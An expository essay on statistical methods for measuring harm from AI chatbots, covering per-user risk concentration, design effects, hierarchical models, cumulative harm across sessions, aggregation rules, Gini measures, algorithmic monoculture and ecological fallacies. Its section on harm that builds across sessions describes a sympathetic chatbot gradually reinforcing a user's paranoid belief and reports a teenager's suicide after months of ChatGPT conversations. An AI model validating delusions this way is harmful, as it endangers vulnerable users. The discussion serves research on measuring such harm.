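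A million users have 76,000 severe conversations whether risk is equal or concentrated. With equal risk, these conversations involve about 73,000 people, nearly all of them once, while with concentrated risk they involve 10,000 people, who average 7.6 each. If risk is concentrated, a company might do best to offer those 10,000 people individual help. This would achieve little if risk were equal, because few users would have a second severe conversation.

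More generally, let rᵢ be user i's risk per conversation and m the number of conversations. The share of users affected is

1 − average of (1 − rᵢ)ᵐ.

Because (1 − r)ᵐ is convex, variation in rᵢ raises the average chance of having no severe conversations and lowers the share of users affected. The share is therefore highest when all users have equal risk, as long as each user's conversations are independent given that user's risk. Without that assumption, the limits are a little wider. The share could be as high as 7.6% if no user had more than one severe conversation, or as low as 0.076% if a few users had all the severe conversations and no other kind.

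To distinguish equal from concentrated risk, researchers could draw two random conversations from each of a million users and count the users for whom both are severe. They would expect fewer than one such user if risk is equal (1,000,000 × 0.00076²) and about 58 in the concentrated case (10,000 × 0.076²). People would have to read the pairs, because a classifier that repeatedly mistakes one novelist's drafts for delusions would produce the same pattern.

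Users also differ in how many conversations they have. Suppose 90% of users have 50 conversations a year and 10% have 550, which keeps the average at 100. Even at the same rate of 0.076% per conversation, about 4% of the light users and 34% of the heavy users would have a severe conversation during the year. The real gap may well be larger. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found more emotional cues in heavy users' conversations than in those of a comparison group. Its researchers warn that averaging or sampling across the whole platform may hide effects on a small group.

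### The design effect

Repeat users also affect how precisely a sample can measure the rate itself. A hundred conversations from one person usually contain less information than one conversation each from a hundred people. How much less depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the share of variation in scores that lies between users rather than within them. It is 0 if every user has the same risk and 1 if each user's conversations are either all severe or all harmless.

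Take k users with m conversations each, so n = km conversations in all. Let σ² be the variance of one score, and assume that different users are independent. Two conversations from the same user have covariance ρσ², and each user has m(m − 1) ordered pairs of them. The variance of one user's total is therefore

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up k users and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

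(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If conversations were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for household surveys. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and confidence intervals widen by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

In the concentrated case, ρ is (0.01 × 0.076² − 0.00076²) / (0.00076 × 0.99924), or about 0.075. Suppose an analyst scores 100 conversations from each of 1,000 users. Treating all 100,000 conversations as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.059% to 0.093%. But the design effect is about 8.5, so the sample is equivalent to fewer than 12,000 independent conversations, and the proper interval is roughly 0.026% to 0.126%. The interval is this wide because a sample of 1,000 users contains about ten high-risk people, and could easily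 have contained six or fifteen.

The design effect depends on the number of conversations per user in the sample, not the user's total. Scoring one conversation from each of 100,000 users would bring it down to 1. A thin random sample of a large service's traffic comes close to this, so clustering by user probably doesn't make the Claude study's narrow intervals much too narrow. But a sample with one conversation per user can't show how risk varies between users. Picking one conversation from each user also gives light and heavy users equal weight, so to recover the overall rate, the analyst must weight each conversation by its user's total number of conversations.

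Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested several corrections to confidence intervals on simulated data. The data had 2,000 people with 60 texts each, and the classifier was more accurate on some people's writing than on others', with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, the design effect is 3.9, so an uncorrected interval is only half as wide as it should be. By the formula, a nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value about 68% of the time. In samples of 20 people, replacing n with the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%. A further correction for having only 20 people, which is a small sample however much each person has written, raised it to 94.7%.

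The same problem arises in test sets whose questions share a source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tend to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong, so the intraclass correlation averages 0.896 and the design effect is about 40. Roughly 5,000 questions carry as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that gets 75% right, the margin of error grows from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark can't distinguish the three leading models.

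Safety tests often contain many variants of one harmful request, so the same risk applies to them. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 458 independent prompts without a single harmful reply to shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1% towards a rate of 0.5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough. If a set of that size consisted of groups of ten similar prompts with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, its effective size would be about 270, and by this rough correction a tenfold shift would take 870 prompts.

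### Hierarchical models

The design effect corrects an interval but doesn't estimate anyone's individual risk. A hierarchical model estimates the average risk and its spread across users together. A common version assumes

log(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

Here μ sets the typical risk and τ sets how much risk varies between users. Modeling the log-odds of rᵢ keeps every rᵢ between 0 and 1. After estimating μ and τ from the data, the analyst can put the resulting distribution of rᵢ into the formula above to estimate the share of users affected over any number of conversations, with an uncertainty interval.

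These models use *partial pooling*, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. Suppose risk follows a smooth curve called a beta distribution, with the same mean (0.076%) and intraclass correlation (0.075) as in the concentrated case. A user with one severe conversation out of three has a raw rate of 33%, but the model's estimate is 6.6%, because one flag in three conversations is weak evidence of an extreme risk. For a user with 33 severe conversations out of 100, the estimate is 29%, much closer to the raw rate because there is more data.

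The choice of curve affects the estimated number of people harmed. Under this beta distribution, 2.1% of users would have at least one severe conversation in 100, about twice the 1% in the concentrated case, even though the mean and the intraclass correlation are identical. Analysts who report this number should therefore try more than one curve. When harms are rare, most users in any sample will have no flags, and the estimate will depend largely on the few who have several.

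Government evaluators already recommend hierarchical models for tests of AI systems, where questions are grouped by topic much as conversations are grouped by user. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits these models. They argue that "flat" models, which ignore the grouping, produce overconfident conclusions. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two topic accuracies.

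Luettgau and colleagues are right that the plain average overestimates general ability, but it is the correct average for an expected count of harms, provided the mix of questions matches real traffic. If 84% of a chatbot's conversations concern one topic, 84% of the harms could come from it, and weighting every topic equally would produce the wrong total. The example also has only two topics, too few to show much about how topics vary in general, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

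*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second estimate has a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions could have given a different score. Similarly, an insurer that has scored every conversation with last year's customers can describe that year without accounting for uncertainty from sampling customers, but it has to account for that uncertainty when predicting the following year.

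NIST compared methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. Hierarchical models gave narrower intervals for the wider claim than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. They were more consistent when answering the same table question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Applying this method to users would show whether a 0.076% rate comes from a few people who are nearly always at risk or many who are occasionally at risk.

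### Harm that builds across sessions

The calculations so far assume that a scorer can recognize a harmful conversation by reading it, but some harms may not be recognizable in any one conversation. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and each of ten conversations with a sympathetic chatbot multiplies the odds by 1.5. By the end he thinks the chance is 86%, yet no conversation has moved him by more than about 10 percentage points. A judge that flags only large shifts would pass all ten, and the expected count of harmful conversations would be zero.

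*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) defines accumulative risk as risk that develops through "the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback" of interactions, and stresses that it is more than a count of small failures. Hearing an answer again can make it seem more credible. Details a user discloses for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. Order can also matter. A request for personal information may be more persuasive once the user trusts the chatbot, and a later reply can undo an earlier mistake.

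Li and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect". They argue that finding no unacceptable reply among sampled outputs doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. This is correct, but it doesn't show that accumulative harms are common. Their case rests largely on an analogy with social media, and they present it as a set of mechanisms to investigate. Repeated use can also help people. Li and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little change for the rest. The average effect across such a group could be near zero while some of its members were doing badly. Searching for those members by subgroup can mislead, because with enough subgroups, some will appear harmed by chance.

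Clinicians offer more direct evidence. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) write in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Cases like this show that some users deteriorate over long periods, but not how often this happens or what part the chatbot played. Common tests match such histories poorly. Even among tests that go beyond a single reply, many stop after about five turns, while the harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges.

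Conversation length also affects how a model behaves. Morrin and colleagues cite an OpenAI test with conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. A failure rate measured in short conversations could therefore be too low for the users who talk longest.

OpenAI has since tried to carry information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then reply more carefully to a request that looks harmless on its own because of something the user wrote the week before.

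OpenAI tested its changes on difficult simulated cases and reported these improvements in the rate of safe replies:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The results across several conversations are good evidence that earlier sessions contain information missing from the latest one, but they are harder to use for estimating risk. OpenAI gives no starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors that could carry over into a user's later conversations. The work also covers only acute danger, not the slow growth of a delusion or of emotional dependence.

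To measure harm of this kind, evaluators have to sample users instead of conversations. Suppose 10,000 people each have three conversations that are alarming only when read together. A random 1% sample of conversations has a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of containing all three from a given person, so it would almost certainly not contain all three from any of the 10,000. A 1% sample of users, with their full histories, would include about 100 of them. But sampling users this way requires a company to keep and examine long records of intimate conversations. Li and colleagues recommend limited retention, consent and secure access, and warn that collecting more personal data for safety can create a new risk.

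Full histories would still leave out what happens away from the screen. Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. They propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. They also want clinicians to report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and changes in medication.

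## Rules for combining scores: sums, maxima, spread and patterns

Even if a company knew exactly how much harm each conversation with its chatbot had done, and to whom, it would still need a composition model, a rule for combining those numbers into an assessment of the whole company. Adding them up makes sense for small overcharges, but not for a leak of customer records, where one conversation can matter more than a million others.

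Organizational psychologists developed rules for combining scores to draw conclusions about teams and firms from employees' survey answers. The examples below apply these rules to AI, a new use that the psychologists' evidence does not cover.

### Five composition models

Chan (1998) describes five models in *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*. The running example is workplace climate, meaning how employees perceive their working environment.

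| Model | Rule | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum or average the members' scores, however much they differ | The sum or average is a valid index |
| Direct consensus | Average the scores only if members agree | High agreement within the group, and a valid average |
| Referent-shift consensus | Ask members about the group instead of themselves, then average if they agree | The same, for the answers about the group |
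| Dispersion | Use the spread of the scores as the group's property | No separate clusters of scores, and a valid measure of spread |
| Process | Match each part of a process in individuals with a counterpart in the group | At each level, the process relates to other things as the theory predicts |

An index is valid if it behaves as the theory predicts. For example, if climate is additive and good for business, firms with higher average scores should perform better.

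Wrongly refused refunds fit the additive model. If a shop's chatbot denies 1,000 customers a €10 refund each, they lose €10,000 in total, whoever they are. The shop could check this total by comparing the scored losses with what it later pays to customers who complain.

A norm of unchecked reliance on AI is different, because a norm exists only if people share it. Suppose ten claims handlers in each of two offices rate from 1 to 5 how often they send an AI assistant's drafts without checking them. In the first office, two answer 2, six answer 3 and two answer 4. In the second, five answer 1 and five answer 5. Both averages are 3, but nobody in the second office behaves that way. Klein and Kozlowski, in *From Micro to Meso*, make the same point about a team that splits over whether its leader is charismatic. A common index of agreement is

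r_wg = 1 − (observed variance) / (variance if people answered at random).

Random answers on a five-point scale have a variance of 2. The index is therefore 0.8 in the first office (1 − 0.4/2) and −1 in the second (1 − 4/2), so a direct consensus model would rule out averaging the second office's answers.

Under a referent-shift model, researchers would ask the handlers whether their colleagues check drafts. The answers may not match the handlers' own habits, since a careful handler can believe that everyone else sends drafts unchecked. Klein and Kozlowski cite some evidence that people agree more when asked about the group, though they have often agreed closely when asked about themselves too.

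Unequal treatment should be measured with a dispersion model, because the harm lies in the differences between people. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 10% of refunds overall, but 40% for customers who write in a second language and 2.5% for everyone else. Chan warns against using a single variance when scores form clusters like these. The analyst should look for what separates the clusters and may have to study the subgroups instead of the whole group. Variances can also differ because two groups use the same rating scale differently. An AI judge that misreads second-language messages could likewise create a false difference between customers.

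The process model describes how similar changes happen in individuals and in groups. In Chan's example, one employee's separate beliefs about safety practices merge into a single belief over time, while the employees' views of safety converge. The correlation between one person's beliefs corresponds to the agreement between people. Reliance on AI could develop in a similar way. An employee who finds few errors in AI drafts might check fewer of them, and a department that finds few errors in its audits might run fewer audits. No formula converts one process into the other, so a researcher would have to show at both levels that finding few errors leads to less checking.

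Chan considers only group properties that every member helps to form and no single member determines. This excludes cases such as a chatbot exposing a whole customer database in one conversation.

### Composition and compilation

In the chapter *A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations*, first published in 2000, Kozlowski and Klein (2012) distinguish two ways that members' contributions can combine into a group property. In *composition*, members contribute much the same thing, and the group property is a larger version of it. In *compilation*, different contributions form a pattern. Rowers in a racing crew must all pull equally hard at the same moment, so the crew's effort resembles each rower's. A baseball team can win through many combinations of pitching, fielding and hitting, and averaging the players' performances would not show which combination it used.

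Kozlowski and Klein place six forms along a range from composition to compilation. The table lists each form with a possible AI counterpart.

| Form | Rule | Example from groups of people | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Average, once members agree | A rowing crew | Staff share a habit of sending AI drafts unchecked |
| Pooled constrained | Sum of contributions that vary within limits | Salespeople who risk dismissal if they sell too little | Wrong refusals by a chatbot that handles only refunds of €5 to €15 |
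| Pooled unconstrained | Sum of contributions of any size | Absences and accidents | Wrong refusals of refunds of any size |
| Minimum or maximum | One member sets the value | The slowest climber in a mountaineering team | One conversation leaks the customer database |
| Variance | Spread of contributions | Demographic diversity | A chatbot serves some customers worse than others |
| Patterned | Clusters, networks or other configurations | Colleagues who each remember a different part of a job | Millions of people receive the same answer |

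The two classifications overlap. Hernaus, Potočnik and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel empirical research*, match the additive model to pooled unconstrained emergence, the consensus models to convergent emergence and the dispersion model to variance. They also cite a study of banks that used the average of employees' answers to measure the level of service climate, and the standard deviation of the same answers to measure its strength. A company could likewise report its chatbot's overall error rate and how much that rate varies between groups of customers.

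Accident counts are a borderline case between composition and compilation. Kozlowski and Klein suggest that a count is closer to composition when many members contribute to it, as with cases of stress, and closer to compilation when a few people's acts produce most of it, as with serious accidents. By the same reasoning, a total of small billing errors describes a chatbot's usual performance, while a total that depends on two disastrous conversations mostly describes those conversations.

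They also argue that the same type of harm can require different rules in different systems. For data leaks, the maximum is the right rule if one successful attack exposes every record. If the chatbot can open only the account of the customer it is talking to, each leak exposes one person, so the scores should be summed. An engineer who limits the chatbot's access therefore changes both the size of the harm and the right way to combine the scores.

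### Two chatbots with the same average score

Two online shops use chatbots for refunds and account questions. An evaluator scores each conversation by how many euros it costs the customer. The figures are invented.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm | 1,000 wrong refusals of €10 | One leak of card details, costing €2,000 |
| Mean score | €1 | €1 |
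| Sum | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| Maximum | €10 | €2,000 |
| Standard deviation | €3 | €45 |

Shop A's problem is five times as large as Shop B's by the sum, but Shop B's is 200 times as large by the maximum. Shop B is also worse by standard deviation, because squaring gives one large loss more weight than many small ones.

Shop A can budget for its losses if they recur every month. Budgeting is harder for Shop B, because one leak is weak evidence of how often leaks happen or how much the next will cost. Maxima also tend to rise with the number of conversations, since a chatbot that has five times as many has more chances to produce a terrible one. A fair comparison of the two maxima would therefore use the same number of conversations from each shop.

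Neither standard deviation shows whether a shop treats some customers worse than others. Suppose 2,000 of Shop A's conversations are with people writing in a second language, and 800 of its 1,000 wrong refusals occur there. Their average loss is €4, compared with €0.25 for everyone else. The standard deviation across conversations is €3, as it would be if both groups lost €1 on average. The standard deviation between the group averages, weighted by group size, is

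√(0.2 × (4 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.25 − 1)²) = €1.50,

and it would be zero if the groups fared equally. To measure unequal treatment, Shop A therefore has to record which group each customer belongs to.

### Why severity grades cannot simply be averaged

Most harm scores are grades such as mild, moderate and severe, which have an order but no known distances between them. Unlike amounts in euros, grades must be given numbers before they can be added, and the choice of numbers can change which problem looks worse.

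In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, the numbers assigned to the severity grades determine which type of distortion has the higher average score, even when those numbers keep the grades in order. Action distortion potential was more common than reality distortion potential at mild or above (3.0% of conversations against 2.2%) and at moderate or above (0.90% against 0.49%), but less common at severe (0.02% against 0.08%). If the four grades from none to severe count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, action distortion has the higher average, 0.040 against 0.027. If they count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that each grade above mild is ten times as bad as the one below, reality distortion has the higher average, 0.134 against 0.126.

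A little algebra shows when the choice matters. Let sₖ be the number given to grade k, with s₀ = 0 for no harm, and let Qₖ be the share of conversations at grade k or above. With M grades above zero,

average = (s₁ − s₀)Q₁ + (s₂ − s₁)Q₂ + … + (s_M − s_{M−1})Q_M.

Every step sₖ − sₖ₋₁ is positive, so if one problem has the larger share at or above every grade, it has the higher average whatever the step sizes are. If the order of the shares changes from one grade to another, as it does here, the ranking depends on the step sizes, and a study that records only the order of the grades has not measured them. Publishing the share at or above each grade lets readers see which case applies.

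### Lorenz curves and Gini indices

Economists describe the concentration of incomes with a Lorenz curve. To draw one for harm, sort the cases from least to most harmful, then plot the cumulative share of harm against the cumulative share of cases. The Gini index is

G = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve).

The index is 0 when every case does equal harm and approaches 1 when a single case does all of it. If a share q of cases do equal harm and the rest do none, the index is 1 − q, so it is 0.90 for Shop A and 0.9995 for Shop B. Doubling every loss would change neither figure. The index describes how concentrated harm is but not how much there is, so a company should report it alongside the total.

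A Lorenz curve requires adding up harm, which ordered grades don't allow. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose AIH, a measure that uses only ranks. If fⱼ is the share of cases at rank j out of M, AIH is the area under the line through the points (f₁ + … + fₖ, k/M). They applied it to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents from a public database. They ranked cases by which of nine groups was harmed, with artists lowest and the general public highest. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

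AIH does not avoid the problem it is meant to solve. The part of the area that belongs to rank j has width fⱼ and average height (j − ½)/M, so

AIH = Σ fⱼ(j − ½)/M = (average rank − ½)/M.

AIH is the average of the grades, with equal steps between them, converted to a different scale. It doesn't measure concentration either. With three grades, AIH is 0.5 both when every case is moderate and when half are mild and half severe. Vei and colleagues prove that AIH is a linear function of an older index based on average rank, and they treat this result as support for the measure.

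The order of the groups also affects the scores. When Vei and colleagues swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, the ranking of harms barely changed. But across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. Anyone who uses the 0.85 has to justify ranking harm to the general public above harm to vulnerable groups.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several ratings at once by plotting every subset's share of the incidents and its share of the total for each rating. The paper uses this method to combine the three ratings and calculates Gini indices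 for each kind of harm.

| | AIH, direct harm | Multidimensional Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 0.250 (lowest of ten) | 0.461 (highest of ten) |
| Malicious content | 0.359 (highest of ten) | 0.359 (lowest of ten) |

The two rankings are nearly opposite because this Gini index measures how unevenly incidents are distributed over the five positive severity levels. Its formula gives 0.462 if every incident has the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm almost reaches that value, and its AIH corresponds to an average rating of 1, so it ranks first because nearly every incident received the lowest positive rating.

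Giudici and colleagues warn that high index values do not by themselves indicate greater severity or prevalence. They suggest that high-ranking categories may deserve closer examination when setting priorities, but the index gives no reason to examine environmental harm more closely. Lorenz and Gini measures are more useful for harms measured in real units, such as euros lost or days in hospital.

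### Better individual work, less collective variety

All these rules start from a score for each case, so they can miss group properties that depend on how the cases relate to each other. If 100 founders ask a chatbot to name their companies and all receive the same excellent name, a judge scoring each answer separately could give every one full marks, and the total would be the same as for 100 different names of equal quality. To detect the duplication, an evaluator has to compare the answers, for example by averaging the similarity of all 4,950 pairs.

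In the best-known experiment on this, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found those writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But the stories were also more similar to each other than stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while writers as a group produce a narrower range of work.

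Other studies found similar results. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays. The effect also appears outside writing and chatbots. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes research on 52,000 chess players, whose individual play improved with AI feedback while their opening moves became more alike.

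How much AI reduces diversity depends on how people use it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, reports less diverse ideas only in some settings, and its estimates of the creative benefit varied widely between studies. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reviews research in which work becomes more alike when AI helps people come up with ideas, but much less so when people have the ideas and AI refines them. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), AI-only groups started ahead of human groups but lost diversity over time. Mixed groups of people and AI started lower, improved gradually and kept a balance between quality and diversity.

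The design of the AI system may also affect how varied people's ideas are. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a benefit from giving the AI different personas. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies have tested only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users. These studies therefore give little basis for predicting how variety would change under other designs. If people who use the same system are drawn towards the same ideas, the harm depends partly on the system's market share, which a score for a single answer cannot include.

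Results also depend on how researchers define variety. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a story-writing experiment in which stories averaged 3.45 genres without AI and 4.07 in the group that left the most creative work to AI. But as AI did more, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction, so the collection as a whole lost some of the material that only its writers could have contributed.

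There is less evidence about whole societies. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that people who rely on the same models for information will get similar accounts of the world, which could narrow a society's shared knowledge. That is a plausible extension of the experiments, but they mostly measured creative tasks. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) adds that automated comparisons of text can miss differences that human readers would notice. The writers it studied also worked alone, whereas people in teams conform to and inspire one another.

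The same paper suggests protecting the stage when people come up with ideas independently, for instance by limiting contact between subgroups until each has explored its own ideas. It treats this as a design problem for groups because an individual who gives up a helpful tool bears the whole disadvantage and gains little of the collective benefit.

### When every system rejects the same people

Uniform decisions can do more direct harm than uniform stories. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this with the ratio

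homogenization = (observed share of people who fail everywhere) / (expected share).

Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, 12.5% of people who apply to all three are rejected by all three (0.5³). If the employers all use the same model, 50% are, so the ratio of the observed share to the share expected under independence is 4. Audits of individual employers would not detect the difference, because each employer's rejection rate is 50% in both cases. Dividing by the expected share matters because when systems make more errors, more people will be failed by all of them, even if the errors are independent.

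Different models can also make similar decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms and independent random preferences, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, the figure was around 20%. This does not estimate how many people AI excludes unfairly, because some of those applicants may have been poor candidates and the simulation gave every firm the same job description.

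Data from real employers show a smaller effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined decisions by hiring algorithms from pymetrics, which supplies some of its models to several employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

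*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Sharing one only changes who they are, though the paper accepts that this would be especially concerning if it raised the risk for people of a particular race or gender. The objection is correct about the total in a single round of hiring, but it doesn't apply to loans or refunds, where one company's refusal doesn't leave more for somebody else.

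Even in hiring, the pattern can matter over time. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 900 jobs in each of ten rounds, so there are 1,000 exclusions in total however they are distributed. A shared algorithm that never changes its ranking could leave the same 100 people out of work every time. If each round instead excluded a new random 100, about 650 people would miss out at least once, and almost nobody would miss out in more than five rounds.

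## Errors of inference between individuals and groups

A company can combine harm scores into a figure for each office, product or country and then compare those groups. Suppose it finds that offices where staff use AI more also have more mistakes. This does not show that the employees who use AI most make more of the mistakes. A correlation across groups can be much stronger than the correlation across their members, or run in the opposite direction.

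### Robinson's literacy study

The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using data from the 1930 US census. He calculated how illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth, first for individuals aged ten and over, then for the percentages in the 48 states and in nine larger regions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
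|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate is still only 0.2 among individuals, because most people in both groups could read and race therefore predicts any one person's literacy poorly. Averaging over a region cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so the regional percentages of Black people and illiterate people are almost perfectly correlated. The correlation also depends on where the boundaries are, since it is 0.773 when the same people are grouped by state and 0.946 when they are grouped by region.

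For foreign birth, even the sign changes. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US, but immigrants lived disproportionately in states where illiteracy was low. These invented figures show how that can reverse the relation:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share of population | 20% | 2% |
| Illiteracy among the foreign-born | 10% | 10% |
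| Illiteracy among the native-born | 1% | 6% |
| Illiteracy overall | 2.8% | 6.1% |

In both states, immigrants are more likely than native-born residents to be illiterate. But State A has less than half the illiteracy rate of the other state, despite having ten times the share of immigrants, because its native-born residents are much more literate.

### Splitting the covariance

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Let X be 1 for a foreign-born person and 0 for anyone else, and let Y be 1 for an illiterate person and 0 for anyone else. Write x̄ and ȳ for the overall averages and x_g and y_g for the averages in a person's own state. Then

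X − x̄ = (X − x_g) + (x_g − x̄),

and the same holds for Y. Multiplying the two expressions gives four products. Two of them mix a person's deviation from the state average with the state's deviation from the national average. These cancel out, because deviations from a state's own average sum to zero within that state. What remains is

Cov(X, Y) = (average covariance within groups) + (covariance of the group averages),

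where larger groups count for more in both terms.

If States A and B have equal populations, the first term is 0.0076 and the second is −0.0015, so the total is 0.0061. The relation among individuals is positive because the first term outweighs the second. A researcher who has only state percentages can calculate the second term but not the first.

To turn covariances into correlations, let η_X² be the share of the variation in X that lies between groups, and η_Y² the same share for Y. If r is the correlation among individuals, r_b the correlation between group averages and r_w the correlation within groups, then

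r = η_X·η_Y·r_b + √(1 − η_X²)·√(1 − η_Y²)·r_w.

Setting r_b equal to r gives the condition under which the two levels agree:

r_w = r × (1 − η_X·η_Y) / [√(1 − η_X²)·√(1 − η_Y²)].

The fraction is never below 1, because (1 − ab)² exceeds (1 − a²)(1 − b²) by (a − b)². The two levels can therefore agree only if the correlation within groups is at least as strong as the correlation overall. Robinson thought this so unlikely in practice that he told researchers not to substitute group correlations for individual ones. The levels would agree, apart from chance, if people were assigned to states at random, but people don't choose their homes, employers or chatbots at random.

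Regression slopes give a more intuitive condition. Suppose the average value of Y for a person in group g is

a + bX + c·x_g.

Within a group, the slope is b. Averaging over each group's members gives y_g = a + (b + c)x_g, so the slope between groups is b + c. The two slopes are equal when c is zero, that is, when the group's average of X doesn't help predict a member's outcome once we know the member's own X. In the literacy example, c is negative because people in states with many immigrants were more likely to be able to read, wherever they were born.

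### Replies to Robinson

Some researchers tried to recover individual rates from group totals, and in 1953 Duncan and Davis showed that the totals at least set limits on those rates. Robinson's data for New England include 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in a population of 6.7 million. Illiteracy among Black residents could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, since the 244,000 might have included all of them or none. Among white residents it had to be between 2.5% and 3.7%. The true rates were 5.3% for Black residents and 3.6% for white residents. Such limits are always correct, but they are usually narrow only for a group that makes up most of the population.

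Leo Goodman proposed fitting a straight line to the group percentages and reading off the rates at 0% and 100%. This works if each group's rate is unrelated to its share of the population. In the two-state example the two are related, and the line implies an illiteracy rate of −12% among the foreign-born. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that a more general form of the regression can test for this bias.

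In *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, the political scientist Gary King explains that he combined the two approaches in a 1997 book. McCue recounts that, in the dispute that followed, the statistician David Freedman and colleagues produced datasets on which King's method performed badly. Surveys avoid the problem by asking individuals directly, but *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) points out that respondents may be unrepresentative and may misreport what they did.

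Others thought that researchers had drawn too broad a lesson from Robinson. In 2009 S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues reanalyzed the census data. Harvard Medical School reports that they found no fault in Robinson's calculations but thought he had ignored the states' laws. States with legal segregation had higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents, with a larger effect on Black residents. A study that recorded only each person's race and literacy would have missed this pattern.

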